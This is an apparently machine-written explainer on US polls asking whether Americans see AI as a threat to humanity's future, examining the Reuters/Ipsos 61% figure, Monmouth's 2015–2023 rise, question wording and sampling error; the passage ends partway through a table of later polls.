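# Media polls finding that Americans see AI as a threat to humanity's future

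## What are these polls, and how do they work?

In May 2023 a poll by the news agency Reuters and the polling company Ipsos found that 61% of Americans think artificial intelligence could endanger humanity's future. Most people saw the number in the headline of Reuters' *AI threatens humanity’s future, 61% of Americans say* (2023), and it is probably still the best-known statistic about public fear of AI. Other news organisations and several university polling institutes have asked Americans similar questions, some before that poll and more since, and the answers have often leaned the same way. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from September of that year, puts the figure at 73%.

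The 61% figure is probably higher than the share of Americans who expect AI to destroy humanity. Five weeks before that poll, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were that AI would cause the end of the human race, and 46% said they were concerned. In mid-2026, after three more years of news about AI, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reported that 27% of registered voters thought human extinction from AI likely. All of these figures can be right, since a person can agree that something could happen and still think it unlikely. To interpret any of them, readers need to know who ran the poll, whom they asked, and how.

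Existential risk from AI, the technical name for this fear, means the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation. At the end of May 2023, hundreds of AI scientists and executives, including Geoffrey Hinton and OpenAI's Sam Altman, signed a one-sentence statement that ranked "the risk of extinction from AI" with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Pollsters soon asked the public about the statement, so it appears in *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a running list kept by the research group AI Impacts. Ipsos (2023) finished its interviews for Reuters two weeks before the statement came out, so nobody in the 61% was reacting to it.

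### Who runs the polls

Ipsos conducts the interviews for Reuters, and the polls carry both names. Politico has a similar arrangement with Public First, a London firm. CBS News works with the polling company YouGov but also has its own pollsters. Anthony Salvanto, who runs the network's surveys, is the first-named writer of CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a story about a September 2026 poll in which most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people.

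Monmouth University, in New Jersey, and Quinnipiac University, in Connecticut, are not media companies. Monmouth's polling institute both sponsored and ran its AI poll, and Quinnipiac's pollsters worked with the university's own schools of computing and business. But both universities write their releases for the press. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an earlier release from March with the same title as September's, has "FOR RELEASE" at the top and a headline in capitals. Both universities also spell out how to pronounce their names ("Mon-muth", "KWIN-uh-pea-ack"), which is mainly useful to newsreaders.

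Campaigners and think tanks also poll on AI. By January 2024, AI Impacts had counted 45 high-quality American surveys and attached warnings to some of them. It cautions that Rethink Priorities, a think tank, may have an agenda and may decide whether to publish a survey after seeing the results. It describes the AI Policy Institute as an advocacy organisation that favours caution. It also warns of a possible agenda in a March 2023 survey by Public First, which polled for Politico three years later. Newspapers and universities have less reason to want a particular answer, but they do want results that make news, and fear for humanity's future is more newsworthy when a majority shares it.

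### From questionnaire to news story

A pollster writes a questionnaire made up of items, which are single questions or statements with answer options. The pollster then recruits a sample, the people who will answer it. After collecting their answers, the pollster has to weight them, counting some people as more than one person and others as less than one, so that the sample resembles the population.

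Weighting matters when groups answer differently, as age groups did in the Monmouth University Poll of January 2023. In that poll, 61% of people aged 55 and over worried about AI as a threat to human existence, compared with 55% of those aged 35 to 54 and 46% of those under 35. After weighting, these groups made up 39%, 33% and 28% of the sample, which gives the overall figure of 55% that Monmouth published. If interviewers had reached the groups in proportions of 60%, 30% and 10%, the same opinions would have produced an unweighted figure of nearly 58%. Ipsos weighted its May 2023 sample by gender, age, race or ethnicity, region, education and party.

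The pollster reports the results in a topline, a document with the exact wording of each item and the share of people who chose each answer. Someone then picks the most interesting numbers for a press release, and a reporter makes another selection for the story. This can take only two days. Ipsos finished interviewing on 15 May 2023 and put out its release on the 16th, and Reuters ran its story on the 17th.

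News reports on these polls often add several answers together into a total that pollsters call a net. In Politico's September 2026 poll, 17% called it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) gives the exact total in its headline, while the Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), a Turkish news agency's report in a Pakistani newspaper, rounds it up to about two-thirds. Both figures combine people who think disaster is nearly certain with people who see a moderate risk.

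### Random samples and volunteers

Monmouth used the older method of telephone interviews, reaching 805 adults, 281 on landlines and 524 on mobile phones. It found 569 of them by random digit dialling and 152 through a commercial list. The other 84 had taken part in earlier Monmouth polls. This is close to a probability sample, which a pollster draws at random from a list covering nearly the whole population, so that almost everybody has some chance of being selected.

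Ipsos's 4,415 respondents came from opt-in panels, which are pools of people who have signed up to take online surveys, and from "river" sampling, which sends people who are browsing other websites straight to a questionnaire. Ipsos acknowledges that the sample "does not rely on a population frame in the traditional sense", meaning that respondents were not drawn from a list of Americans.

An online poll can still use a random sample, because a pollster can recruit people at random and then interview them online. AP-NORC's *May 2023 Methodology* (2023) describes such a panel, which the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC were using in the same week as the Reuters poll. NORC picks households at random from a frame that covers about 97% of them, then contacts them by post, email, telephone or in person. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports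 answers from 1,330 adults on a panel of the same general type. Ipsos also owns one, called KnowledgePanel, which it recruits from randomly chosen postal addresses. Ipsos (2023) used it to interview 1,018 people for a survey with the news site Axios in March 2023. Ipsos therefore chose to use a volunteer sample for the poll that produced the 61% figure, presumably because of cost and size.

Random selection is better in principle, because probability theory then gives an idea of how far off the sample is likely to be. In practice, many of the people selected never answer, and the pollster has to hope that they think like those who do, which reduces the advantage. People who take surveys online may also be more comfortable with technology than others of the same age and education, and no census target corrects for that. This may have little effect on polls about AI, since Monmouth found about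 the same level of worry among people who had heard a lot about AI and people who had heard little or nothing. These problems are not enough to dismiss the 61% figure.

### Margins of error and credibility intervals

If sampling chance were the only source of error, a probability sample's result would fall within the margin of error of the true population figure 95 times in 100. For a simple random sample of *n* people, the margin is at most about 98/√*n* percentage points, or 3.5 points for Monmouth's sample of 805.

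Monmouth reports a margin of error of 5.7 points, whereas a perfectly random sample of the same size would have a margin of about 3.5. The difference comes from what statisticians call the design effect. When some people count for much more than others, the sample carries less information than its size suggests. The two margins imply a design effect of about 2.7, so Monmouth's 805 interviews measure national opinion about as precisely as 300 interviews with a perfectly random sample would. Its 55% is therefore consistent with a true figure anywhere from 49% to 61%, which makes a majority likely but not certain.

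Ipsos reports no margin of error for its poll because, it says, the concept does not apply to online samples without random selection. It instead gives a credibility interval, a measure of uncertainty calculated from a statistical model. The interval's accuracy depends on the assumption that the volunteers, once weighted, answer as a random sample would. For the May 2023 poll, the interval is ±1.8 points, or ±3.3 after an adjustment for a design effect of 1.5. The standard correction, multiplying by the square root of the design effect, would give ±2.2. The published 3.3 happens to equal 1.8 plus 1.5. With any of these intervals, 61% is well above half.

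Other pollsters use the term "margin of error" more loosely. YouGov, in its May 2026 survey for CBS News (2026), and Public First, in its September survey for Politico, each interviewed 2,064 people online. CBS gives a margin of error of ±2.7 points and Politico gives ±2.2. Politico's figure matches the result of the simple formula, so it seems to make no allowance for weighting. YouGov's panel members volunteer, so by Ipsos's standard CBS should not give a margin of error at all.

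All of these ranges account for chance in who ends up in the sample. Monmouth says in its methodology note that question wording can also introduce error or bias. Wording is probably the bigger problem on a subject as far from daily life as the end of humanity.

### One question among many

Finding respondents is the expensive part of a poll, and adding a few more questions costs little, so pollsters often ask about AI in surveys that also cover other topics. The Reuters/Ipsos survey of May 2023 covered the Republican primary, Joe Biden's chances of re-election and the fight in Congress over the debt ceiling. AI comes last in the Ipsos release, in a single paragraph. The previous edition, for which Ipsos (2023) interviewed 4,410 adults in March, also opened with the primary. In Monmouth's poll, the AI questions were numbers 21 to 33 of 39. The one about human existence was number 31, and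 it came after questions about job losses, students cheating with ChatGPT and armed drones that choose which buildings to attack. Those earlier questions may well have made respondents somewhat more worried when they answered it.

Election questions are useful because pollsters repeat them month after month and can track changes in the answers. In May, for example, Ipsos could report that Donald Trump had gained five points among Republicans since March. It had no earlier figure to compare with the 61% on AI, which came from a single-shot item, a question that a pollster asks once or at long and irregular intervals. Such an item can show how people answered in one week, when ChatGPT was less than six months old, but not whether fear was growing.

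Reuters and Ipsos asked a similar question in August 2025, when 58% feared for humankind's future, according to GovTech's *What percentage of Americans think AI is bad for humanity?*. This gives two polls, 27 months apart, which don't show how opinion changed in between. If each has an uncertainty of ±1.8 points, a three-point drop is just large enough to count as real, but at ±3.3 points it is not.

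Repeating a poll can reveal changes that a single poll would miss. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about this in 2023. By September 2026, the share had risen to 61% among liberals and was 44% among conservatives. Someone with only the 2023 numbers would have concluded, correctly at the time, that ideology had little to do with this concern.

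The table below covers polls of all adults. It leaves out polls that surveyed only voters, such as the one behind Jain's 27% or the Fox News poll described in *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara, 2026). The headline figures come from different questions, so the last column does not show a trend.

| Pollster | Date | Sample size | Method | Headline figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
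| Monmouth University Poll | 26–30 January 2023 | 805 | Live telephone, probability sample | 55% worried |
| YouGov | 3 April 2023 | 20,810 | Online, opt-in panel | 46% concerned |
| Reuters/Ipsos | 9–15 May 2023 | 4,415 | Online, opt-in panels and river sampling | 61% see a risk to humankind's future |
| Quinnipiac University | May 2023 | 1,819 | Telephone | 54% see a danger to humanity |
| Reuters/Ipsos | 13–18 August 2025 | 4,446 | Online | 58% see a risk to humankind's future |
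| Politico/Public First | 13–15 September 2026 | 2,064 | Online | 63% see at least a moderate risk |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Released 30 September 2026 | – | – | 73% concerned |

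## What did the 2023 Reuters/Ipsos poll ask, and what does its 61% mean?

Ipsos asked five questions about AI in the May 2023 poll. One was part of a list of possible worries, and 68% said they were very or somewhat concerned about the increased use of AI. The other four each asked how far respondents agreed with a statement, and the 61% comes from one of these. The table lists the four statements in the order of the topline, with shortened wording. Some totals are a point off because of rounding.

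| Statement | Strongly agree | Somewhat agree | Total agree | Total disagree | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI will have consequences that people cannot control | 30% | 37% | 67% | 18% | 16% |
| AI is bad for humanity | 22% | 29% | 52% | 29% | 19% |
| AI's uncontrollable effects may risk humankind's future | 26% | 35% | 61% | 22% | 17% |
| Companies that replace workers with AI should pay a penalty | 32% | 31% | 62% | 20% | 17% |

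None of the four statements is favourable to AI, so a respondent who liked the technology could say so only by disagreeing. The statement about penalising companies to offset the unemployment they cause got one point more agreement than the statement about the risk to humankind, and more respondents strongly agreed with it than with any of the others.

### What does agreeing commit a person to?

In the poll, 61% of respondents agreed that "The uncontrollable effects of artificial intelligence (AI) could be so harmful that it may ...". This is a very weak claim, because "could", "may" and "risk" each express a possibility, so anyone who thinks a catastrophe is conceivable can agree. In its press release, Ipsos changed "may risk" to "would risk", which is a bit stronger than what people had agreed to.

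The statement gives no probability or date, and it doesn't mention extinction. Extinction would end the future of humankind, but a permanent dictatorship or a slow decline in people's ability to think for themselves could also be said to ruin it.

The phrase "the uncontrollable effects" also presupposes that AI has or will have such effects, so a respondent who expects engineers to keep AI under control has no accurate answer to give. Disagreeing could mean that the effects will be controllable, or that they will be uncontrollable but survivable. About a third of the sample had not accepted the premise when asked about it separately: 18% disagreed that AI would have consequences beyond people's control, and 16% didn't know. The topline doesn't show how those people answered the statement about humankind.

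People with very different views could therefore agree with the statement. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone within ten years would agree, and so would someone who puts the chance at one in a thousand over several centuries. Someone who finds extinction absurd might agree because they expect mass unemployment to bring down democratic government. A teacher might be thinking of children who never learn to write for themselves. Even someone who trusts the engineers might agree, reasoning that effects nobody could control would be dangerous by definition. Some respondents had probably never considered the matter and thought the statement sounded plausible, or tended to agree with any statement they were given, which survey researchers call acquiescence.

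Other polls from that spring give a rough idea of how many of the 61% thought extinction likely. Rethink Priorities estimated from an April 2023 survey, listed by AI Impacts, that 22% of Americans considered extinction from AI at least moderately likely within 50 years, and 9% within ten. If that was about right, at least 39 of the 61 percentage points came from people who did not consider extinction within 50 years that likely. In March, Public First had asked how likely advanced AI was to make humanity extinct in the next hundred years. The median answer was 1%, so at least half the public put the chance at 1% or lower. Since 61% and 50% add up to 111%, at least a tenth of the public must have put the chance that low and also agreed with the Reuters/Ipsos statement, assuming both samples represented the country.

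These estimates are shaky because they depend heavily on how a pollster asks for them. When Rethink Priorities asked in June for the probability of extinction by 2100, the median answer was 15%. Even someone who gives that answer is far from expecting extinction.

All of this assumes that respondents weigh the words, and many probably don't. AI Impacts records a 2017 Morning Consult survey in which 50% of people agreed that AI was humanity's greatest existential threat and 31% disagreed. That claim is far stronger than the cautious statement of 2023, since it puts AI above nuclear war. If people read such statements literally, it should have had much less support, even allowing for six years of news about AI. Perhaps many respondents notice that a statement is about AI and danger, and answer according to how they feel about AI in general. To the extent that they do, the 61% measures unease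 and is weak evidence of any particular belief.

### Why did more people see a risk than call AI bad?

The wording did make some difference. Only 52% of the same respondents agreed that AI is bad for humanity, nine points below the 61%. This seems backwards at first, because something can be bad for humanity without ruining its future, but not the reverse, so the milder statement should get more support.

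The likely explanation is the difference between "is" and "could". Saying that AI is bad for humanity is an overall judgment that weighs benefits such as medical research and convenience against harms such as lost jobs and fake videos. Agreeing that AI could put humankind's future at risk only means accepting that one outcome is possible. People can believe both, just as they can be glad that cars exist and also agree that a car could kill them.

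At least 9% of respondents must have agreed that AI may risk humankind's future without agreeing that it is bad for humanity. The real share is probably larger, because some people will have held the reverse view, for instance that AI is bad for workers but no danger to the species, and their answers narrow the gap between the two totals. Similarly, 29% disagreed that AI is bad for humanity but only 22% disagreed that it could endanger humankind, so some people who rejected the first statement did not reject the second.

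The gap is unlikely to be due to chance. It was nine points among Republicans and ten among both Democrats and independents. It appeared again in August 2025, when GovTech reported that 47% thought AI was "bad for humanity", eleven points below the figure for the risk to humankind.

The 61% is therefore probably too high to be the share of Americans who expected AI to destroy humanity's future. Anyone who expected that presumably thought AI was bad for humanity, so their share in May 2023 should not have been above 52%. It was probably well below that, since people had many lesser reasons to call AI bad. The 61% also can't be the share of Americans who were against AI, because it includes people who were undecided about the technology or even liked it.

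### How firm were the answers?

The most common response to the statement about humankind was "somewhat agree", at 35%, while 26% strongly agreed. Because the statement was already hedged, it's hard to know what "somewhat" adds. It might mean that a person partly believes the claim, or believes it but isn't very worried. The 26% is a better guide to how many people felt sure, and it was not unusual for this survey, in which 38% strongly agreed that the middle class and unions, not Wall Street, built the United States.

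Another 17% chose "don't know", while only 7% were unsure whether the increased use of AI concerned them. People can report a worry without having a view on where AI is heading. Still, 17% is low for a question about humanity's future, given how little many Americans knew about AI at the time. In a separate poll on 9 and 10 May, Ipsos (2023) found that 17% were very familiar with the concept of AI, 48% were somewhat familiar and 32% were not familiar. Even if everyone who answered "don't know" about humanity's future was among the 32%, about 15% of adults took a side despite being unfamiliar with AI.

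The undecided also affect how to read the apparent fall in agreement from 61% to 58% by August 2025. Disagreement fell too, from 22% to 20%, while the share who took neither side rose from 17% to 22%. Among people who did take a side, 73% agreed in 2023 (61 out of 83) and 74% in 2025 (58 out of 78), so there is no sign that people had become less afraid. For the later survey, Ipsos (2025) had switched from volunteers to its random panel, KnowledgePanel, which may simply have had more members who were willing to say they weren't sure or who skipped the question. Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025) gives 67% for the statement about control, the same as in 2023.

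The question about AI's increased use has a similar problem. Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026) reported that 73% of respondents were worried that June and compared this with 68% in 2023. Ipsos (2026) also used KnowledgePanel for that survey. Worry may well have grown, but some of the five-point difference could come from the change of panel.

### Did everyone see the statements in the same order?

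A respondent who has just agreed that people won't be able to control AI's consequences may find it easier to agree that its uncontrollable effects could endanger humankind. If everyone saw the statements in the printed order, everyone responded to the one about control first. The published AI pages of the topline have no note on whether the order varied. Some pollsters do publish this information. Pew Research Center (2025) includes the instructions to its survey software, which show that it randomised whether people first answered the questions about AI's benefits or those about its risks.

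The printed order is weak evidence of the order respondents saw, because software seems to have arranged the document by item code. Elsewhere in the topline, Ipsos lists six positions that a presidential candidate might take, and their item numbers run 1, 10, 11, 7, 8, 9, which is how a computer sorts numbers when it treats them as text.

Pollsters often shuffle lists like this one in online surveys, and the AI statements may have been shuffled too. Shuffling would have weakened the effect without removing it, because with four statements in random order, three quarters of respondents would still read at least one other statement critical of AI or of the companies using it before the one about humankind.

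### Republicans, Trump voters and Evangelicals

67% of Republicans saw a risk to humankind, compared with 59% of Democrats and 60% of independents. The eight-point gap between the parties is probably real, because Ipsos gives credibility intervals of 2.6 points for Democrats and 3.0 for Republicans, or about 4 points for the difference. The poll had only 477 independents, with an interval of 5.5 points, so it's not clear whether they differed from either party on this question. Independents were more likely to say they didn't know, at 22% compared with 14% in each party.

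Republicans also gave the gloomier answers on three of the other AI questions, but not on the one about making companies pay:

| Question | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned about the increased use of AI | 69% | 75% |
| AI will have consequences that people cannot control | 67% | 72% |
| AI is bad for humanity | 49% | 58% |
| AI's uncontrollable effects may risk humankind's future | 59% | 67% |
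| Companies that replace workers with AI should pay a penalty | 70% | 57% |

Fear of AI was evidently different from support for acting against the companies that use it. Democrats saw less danger but were 13 points more willing than Republicans to impose the penalty, presumably because of what they already thought about business and unemployment. In June 2026, Reuters reported that 61% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans worried about AI taking a job in their household. Democrats had already been on the anti-AI side of a question about jobs in 2023, so the later result doesn't show that the parties had swapped places.

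Reuters' *AI threatens humanity's future, say 61% of Americans*, as republished by the South African site Daily Maverick, reports that 70% of people who voted for Donald Trump in 2020 agreed that AI could threaten humankind, compared with 60% of Joe Biden's voters. This difference is close to the party gap, as one would expect, since most of Trump's voters were Republicans.

Among Evangelical Christians, 32% strongly agreed with the statement, compared with 24% of other Christians. Reuters doesn't give total agreement for either group, so Evangelicals may have been more likely to see a risk or just more emphatic about it. It also gives no figure for non-Christians. Many Evangelicals are Republicans, but party alone doesn't seem to account for the difference, because 29% of Republicans and 25% of Democrats strongly agreed, a gap half as large. A belief in biblical end times might make talk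 of humanity's future more vivid, but the poll didn't test that.

### How did AI compare with other worries?

Ipsos asked about five worries in the same format, and at least 65% of respondents were concerned about each, so the 68% who were concerned about the increased use of AI is not unusually high for this list.

| Worry | Very concerned | Total concerned | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
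| The 2024 presidential election | 41% | 73% | 78% | 81% |
| The US defaulting on its debt | 34% | 69% | 74% | 71% |
| The increased use of AI | 33% | 68% | 69% | 75% |
| Gun violence or a mass shooting hurting oneself or one's family | 34% | 66% | 79% | 57% |
| A surge of immigration after Title 42 ends | 36% | 65% | 54% | 83% |

(Title 42 was a pandemic-era rule that let officials turn migrants away at the border.)

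Apart from the election, the totals are too close together to rank. AI comes third by total concern and last by the share who were very concerned, but neither position means much when the differences are a point or two. Roughly two-thirds of respondents seem to have been concerned about any serious-sounding subject they were asked about. AI's similar total is still notable because ChatGPT was new, while the other subjects were old and bitter political fights or, in the case of the debt, a crisis that could arrive within weeks. AI also divided the parties less than some of the other subjects, with a gap of six points, compared with 22 on gun violence and 29 on immigration.

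Respondents rated each of the five worries separately and could be very concerned about all of them, so the list doesn't show how much AI mattered to people compared with other issues. Reuters did say that crime and the economy ranked higher than AI, but the figures it cited come from different kinds of questions. Its 77% for crime is the share who said they would be more likely to back a presidential candidate who supports more police funding, on a question with no "don't know" option. Its 82% for the economy is the share concerned about a recession if the government defaulted. The share concerned about the default itself was 69%, one point higher than for AI.

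## What did Monmouth find in 2015 and 2023, and was the rise real?

Unlike Ipsos, Monmouth could compare its result with an earlier one. In spring 2015, more than seven years before ChatGPT came out, it asked Americans how worried they were that machines with AI "could eventually pose a threat to the existence of the human race". When it repeated the question word for word in January 2023, the share who were very or somewhat worried had risen from 44% to 55%.

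| Answer | April 2015 | January 2023 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very worried | 16% | 25% | +9 |
| Somewhat worried | 28% | 30% | +2 |
| Not too worried | 28% | 28% | 0 |
| Not at all worried | 27% | 16% | −11 |
| Don't know (if volunteered) | 1% | 0% | −1 |

The question names the existence of the human race, which the Reuters/Ipsos statement doesn't, though "could eventually pose a threat" is about as hedged.

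The 2015 figure was low by the standards of that survey. Monmouth University Polling Institute (2015) offered the same people the same four answers on other subjects, and 74% were worried about a terrorist attack in the United States, 65% about more race riots and 50% about drugs or gangs where they lived. The best comparison for 2023 is with a question about classified documents found in politicians' homes. Monmouth University Polling Institute (2023) found that 22% were very concerned about the ones in Mike Pence's home, close to the 25% who were very worried about AI's threat to the human race. The comparison is rough because the documents question had three answers instead of four.

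### Is eleven points more than chance?

Live interviewers telephoned random samples of 1,005 adults in 2015 and 805 in 2023. Monmouth published margins of error of 3.1 points for 2015 and 5.7 for 2023, but most of the difference comes from a change in what it reported. The 5.7 includes the precision lost through weighting, whereas Monmouth University Polling Institute's *The Good and Mostly Bad of Artificial Intelligence* (2015) describes the 3.1 as "unadjusted for sample design".

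A 95% margin of error is 1.96 standard errors, so the 2023 figure has a standard error of 5.7 ÷ 1.96, or about 2.9 points. The 2015 standard error depends on how much weighting reduced precision that year, which has to be assumed. Monmouth weighted both samples by region, age, education, gender and race, so it seems reasonable to use the 2023 design effect of about 2.7 for both. The 2015 margin then grows to 3.1 × √2.7, or 5.1 points, and the standard error is 2.6 points. For two independent samples, the standard error of the difference is √(2.9² + 2.6²), or 3.9 points.

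The 11-point rise is 2.8 times its standard error. If opinion had not changed, chance would produce a gap this large in about one pair of polls in 200. The 95% range for the true rise is roughly 3 to 19 points, so we can be fairly certain that there was a rise, but not of its size.

This result doesn't depend much on the guess about the 2015 design effect. With Monmouth's own margin of error of 3.1 points, the rise is 3.3 standard errors. For the rise to fall within the range of chance, the 2015 design effect would have to be above 9, making the 1,005 interviews equivalent to about 110 from a simple random sample, which is hard to believe. Rounding could have turned a true gap of ten points into eleven, but ten would still be 2.6 standard errors. A better reason for doubt is that Monmouth repeated nine questions about attitudes to AI, and this one moved most. But the chance that at least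 one of the nine would move this far by luck is only about 4%, if their errors are independent.

The calculation can't allow for changes in who answers the phone. Monmouth reached 70% of respondents by landline in 2015 and 35% in 2023. Graduates made up 56% of the people interviewed in 2023, according to the sample sizes in Monmouth University Polling Institute's *State of the Union Weakens* (2023), a release from the same interviews. Monmouth weighted them down to 33%. Education matters because in 2015 only 28% of graduates were worried, compared with 54% of people who had gone no further than high school. The 2023 figure therefore relies heavily on 355 people without degrees, and on the assumption that they resembled the people without degrees who didn't answer.

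Changes in the population explain very little of the rise. Adults were older on average in 2023, and older people worry more, but applying each age group's 2015 answers to the 2023 age mix raises the share who are worried by only half a point. People also relied more on computers by 2023, which should have lowered that share, because the heaviest users in 2015 were the least worried.

### How did the answers shift?

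The share of people "not at all" worried fell by 11 points and the share "very" worried rose by nine, while the two groups in the middle hardly changed size. About a tenth of the country may have gone straight from "not at all" to "very" worried. The numbers would be the same if 31 people in every 100 had moved up a single step: 11 from "not at all" to "not too", 11 from "not too" to "somewhat", and nine from "somewhat" to "very". Monmouth interviewed different people each time, so we can't tell from its figures which happened. The smaller shifts seem more likely, although people had almost eight years to make the bigger jump.

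### Why didn't expected harm rise too?

Monmouth also asked in both years whether AI would do more good than harm to society, and the answers barely changed. The share expecting more harm than good was 42% in 2015 and 41% in 2023. The share expecting about equal amounts rose from 43% to 46%, and the share expecting more good fell from 11% to 9%.

These figures also have sampling error, and expected harm could actually have risen by up to six points. But measured worry rose by 11 points while expected harm fell by one, and that 12-point difference is about 2.2 standard errors if the errors in the two questions are unrelated. If people who were worried also tended to expect harm, as seems likely, the standard error is smaller and the evidence for a real difference is stronger.

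The wording of the harm question probably explains much of this. It begins "If computer scientists really were able to develop computers with artificial intelligence", so respondents had to judge AI on the assumption that it existed. Someone who thought in 2015 that AI would be harmful but was centuries away could answer "more harm than good" without being worried. After ChatGPT came out, that person had a reason to start worrying but no particular reason to change their answer.

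People might also have come to expect both more benefit and more harm from AI, such as more medical cures and a greater chance of disaster, and still have answered "about equal". In 2023, 55% of Americans were worried about the human race and 41% expected AI to do more harm than good, so at least 14% were worried without expecting net harm. The same subtraction gives a minimum of 2% for 2015.

General pessimism is a weaker explanation for the rise. The share who thought the country was on the wrong track rose from 66% to 73% between the two polls, and the pandemic may have made it easier to imagine something threatening everybody. But a more pessimistic public should also have expected more harm from AI, and respondents in 2023 didn't expect more than those in 2015.

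The harm question is much older than either poll. A firm called Cambridge Reports asked it in 1987, which gives a baseline:

| Effect of AI on society | 1987 | 2015 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More good than harm | 20% | 11% | 9% |
| About equal | 29% | 43% | 46% |
| More harm than good | 39% | 42% | 41% |

Monmouth describes the public as more pessimistic than a generation ago, which is true in that the share of optimists halved between 1987 and 2023. The share of pessimists barely grew, and most of the shift was to the middle answer. About 12% gave none of the three answers in 1987, compared with 3% in 2023. Excluding them, the share expecting net harm was 44% in 1987 and about 42% in 2023. Cambridge Reports' figures cover only this question, so we can't tell from them whether anyone in 1987 feared for the human race.

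### Did the earlier questions push the answer up?

The worry question was identical in both years, but the questions before it differed. Some of the questions that may have made people more inclined to worry in 2023, such as the one about students cheating, were new that year, as was one about regulation. The table follows the 2023 order, except for the five uses of AI, which Monmouth rotated.

| Question | 2015 | 2023 |
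|---|---|---|
| AI would do more harm than good | 42% | 41% |
| Thinking machines would hurt jobs and the economy | 72% | 73% |
| Thinking machines would hurt quality of life | 54% | 56% |
| *ChatGPT, news articles written by AI, cheating by students* | not asked | new |
| Bad idea: military drones that choose targets | 54% | 63% |
| Bad idea: robotic nurses | 65% | 64% |
| Bad idea: self-driven delivery trucks | 67% | 62% |
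| Bad idea: machines for risky jobs such as mining | 20% | 21% |
| Bad idea: AI decisions on nuclear plant safety | 60% | 58% |
| *Facial recognition in public places (rotated with the five uses above)* | not asked | new |
| *A federal agency to regulate AI* | not asked | new |
| Worried about a threat to the human race | 44% | 55% |

At first glance, an order effect could explain why worry rose but expected harm did not. Answers to all three questions asked before the new material stayed flat, and worry, measured at the end, rose by 11 points.

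The answers about the five uses of AI are evidence against this, though. Those questions came after the ones on ChatGPT and cheating, so if the earlier questions had put people in a darker mood, all five uses should have become less popular. Delivery trucks became more acceptable, and only the drones became less so. Opposition to them rose by nine points, perhaps because people had become warier of machines that might kill.

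That leaves the question on regulation, which came immediately before the one on the human race. It asked about an agency that would regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines, and a respondent could easily infer that AI must be dangerous. Nobody knows how many points this added. To account for the whole rise, it would have had to add 11, which seems like a lot given that 41% of respondents opposed the agency. But if it added only about four, the remaining rise would be small enough to be due to chance. Experiments show that question order can affect answers, so the calculation above is stronger evidence that answers changed than that opinions did.

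The political questions at the start of the 2023 interview are a less likely cause. One asked how much respondents feared lasting damage to the country from their opponents' policies, and 58% said a great deal. But the question on harm from AI came between that question and the one on worry, and its result didn't rise.

Monmouth's definition of AI mentions "computers being able to think for themselves". In *The public supports regulating AI for safety* (2023), Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Impacts suggested that this definition may be "relatively scary", which could help explain why Monmouth's respondents were gloomier than those in other surveys. He also mentioned a recent shift in opinion as a possible cause. The definition may well have raised the level of worry, but it can't have caused the rise, because interviewers read out the same definition in 2015.

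### Age and attention to the news

The Monmouth University Poll's 2023 release says that worry "decreases with age", but in its own figures worry increases with age and is 15 points higher among adults aged 55 and over than among those under 35. The gap was smaller in 2015, when 42% of the youngest group and 49% of the oldest were worried. Between the two polls, worry rose by 12 points among both the middle-aged and the oldest group, but by only four points among the youngest.

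The 2023 sample had just 138 people under 35, with a margin of error of 13.8 points, and the oldest group's margin was 8.1. The margin for the difference between them is about 16 points, so a gap of 15 falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The gap is probably real, because Pew found a similar pattern later in 2023. In Pew's survey, 61% of people over 65 were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 42% of those aged 18 to 29, according to Fox News. Monmouth's younger respondents were less worried, but 76% of them wanted the federal agency, compared with just under half of everyone older.

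Worry varied little with how much people had heard about AI in either 2015 or 2023. In 2015, 44% of people who had heard a lot about recent developments were worried, compared with 42% of those who had heard a little and 47% of those who had heard nothing. The share who had heard a lot almost tripled between the two polls, from 12% to 35%, but that can't be the only reason worry rose, because it must also have risen among people who paid little attention.

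This makes it hard to attribute the whole rise to ChatGPT, even though 60% had heard of products like it. Some evidence also suggests that a majority was worried before ChatGPT existed. In April 2019 the pollster Scott Rasmussen and the research firm HarrisX asked 1,004 registered voters about AI, and Palmer (2019) reported in the *Daily Mail* that 57% considered it a threat to the human race. That poll makes an earlier rise plausible, but it doesn't show that Monmouth's figure had already passed 50% by then, because it covered only registered voters and asked a different question.

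General unease about AI seems to have grown mostly after Monmouth's 2023 interviews. *Concerns About Artificial Intelligence on the Rise*, a summary by the political polling project America's New Majority Project, reports that Pew found 38% of Americans more concerned than excited in December 2022 and 52% later in 2023. A third Monmouth poll at the end of 2023 might have found considerably more worry than the second.

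### Why is there no third poll?

Monmouth University closed its polling institute in July 2025, according to the Wikipedia article *Monmouth University Polling Institute*. The university's president, Patrick Leahy, had announced in March, in *Important Update on the Monmouth University Polling Institute* (2025), that it would close on 1 July. He said public polling no longer fitted the university's strategy and had become harder and more expensive. The institute's last reports, which Monmouth still listed on its website in January 2026, include polls on tariffs, the presidential race and the World Cup, but none on AI.

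To get a figure that readers could safely compare with the 55%, another pollster would have to ask the same question by telephone, after the same earlier questions. The September 2026 polls used different wordings, so they can't extend the series.

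## What have later media polls asked and found?

Most pollsters who covered the subject after Monmouth and Ipsos wrote new questions. The table gives four of the best-known results. In each poll, more than half of respondents gave an answer that sounds like fear for humanity. The totals range from 53% to 73%, but the questions differ so much that wording could account for most of that range.

| Poll | Question, in brief | Answers | Neither side or no answer |
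|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, May 2023 | Will AI threaten humanity or help it? | Threaten 54%, help 31% | 15% |
| Yahoo News/YouGov, October 2025 | How likely is it that AI will destroy humanity? | Very 20%, somewhat 34%, not very 32%, not at all 14% | Not an option |
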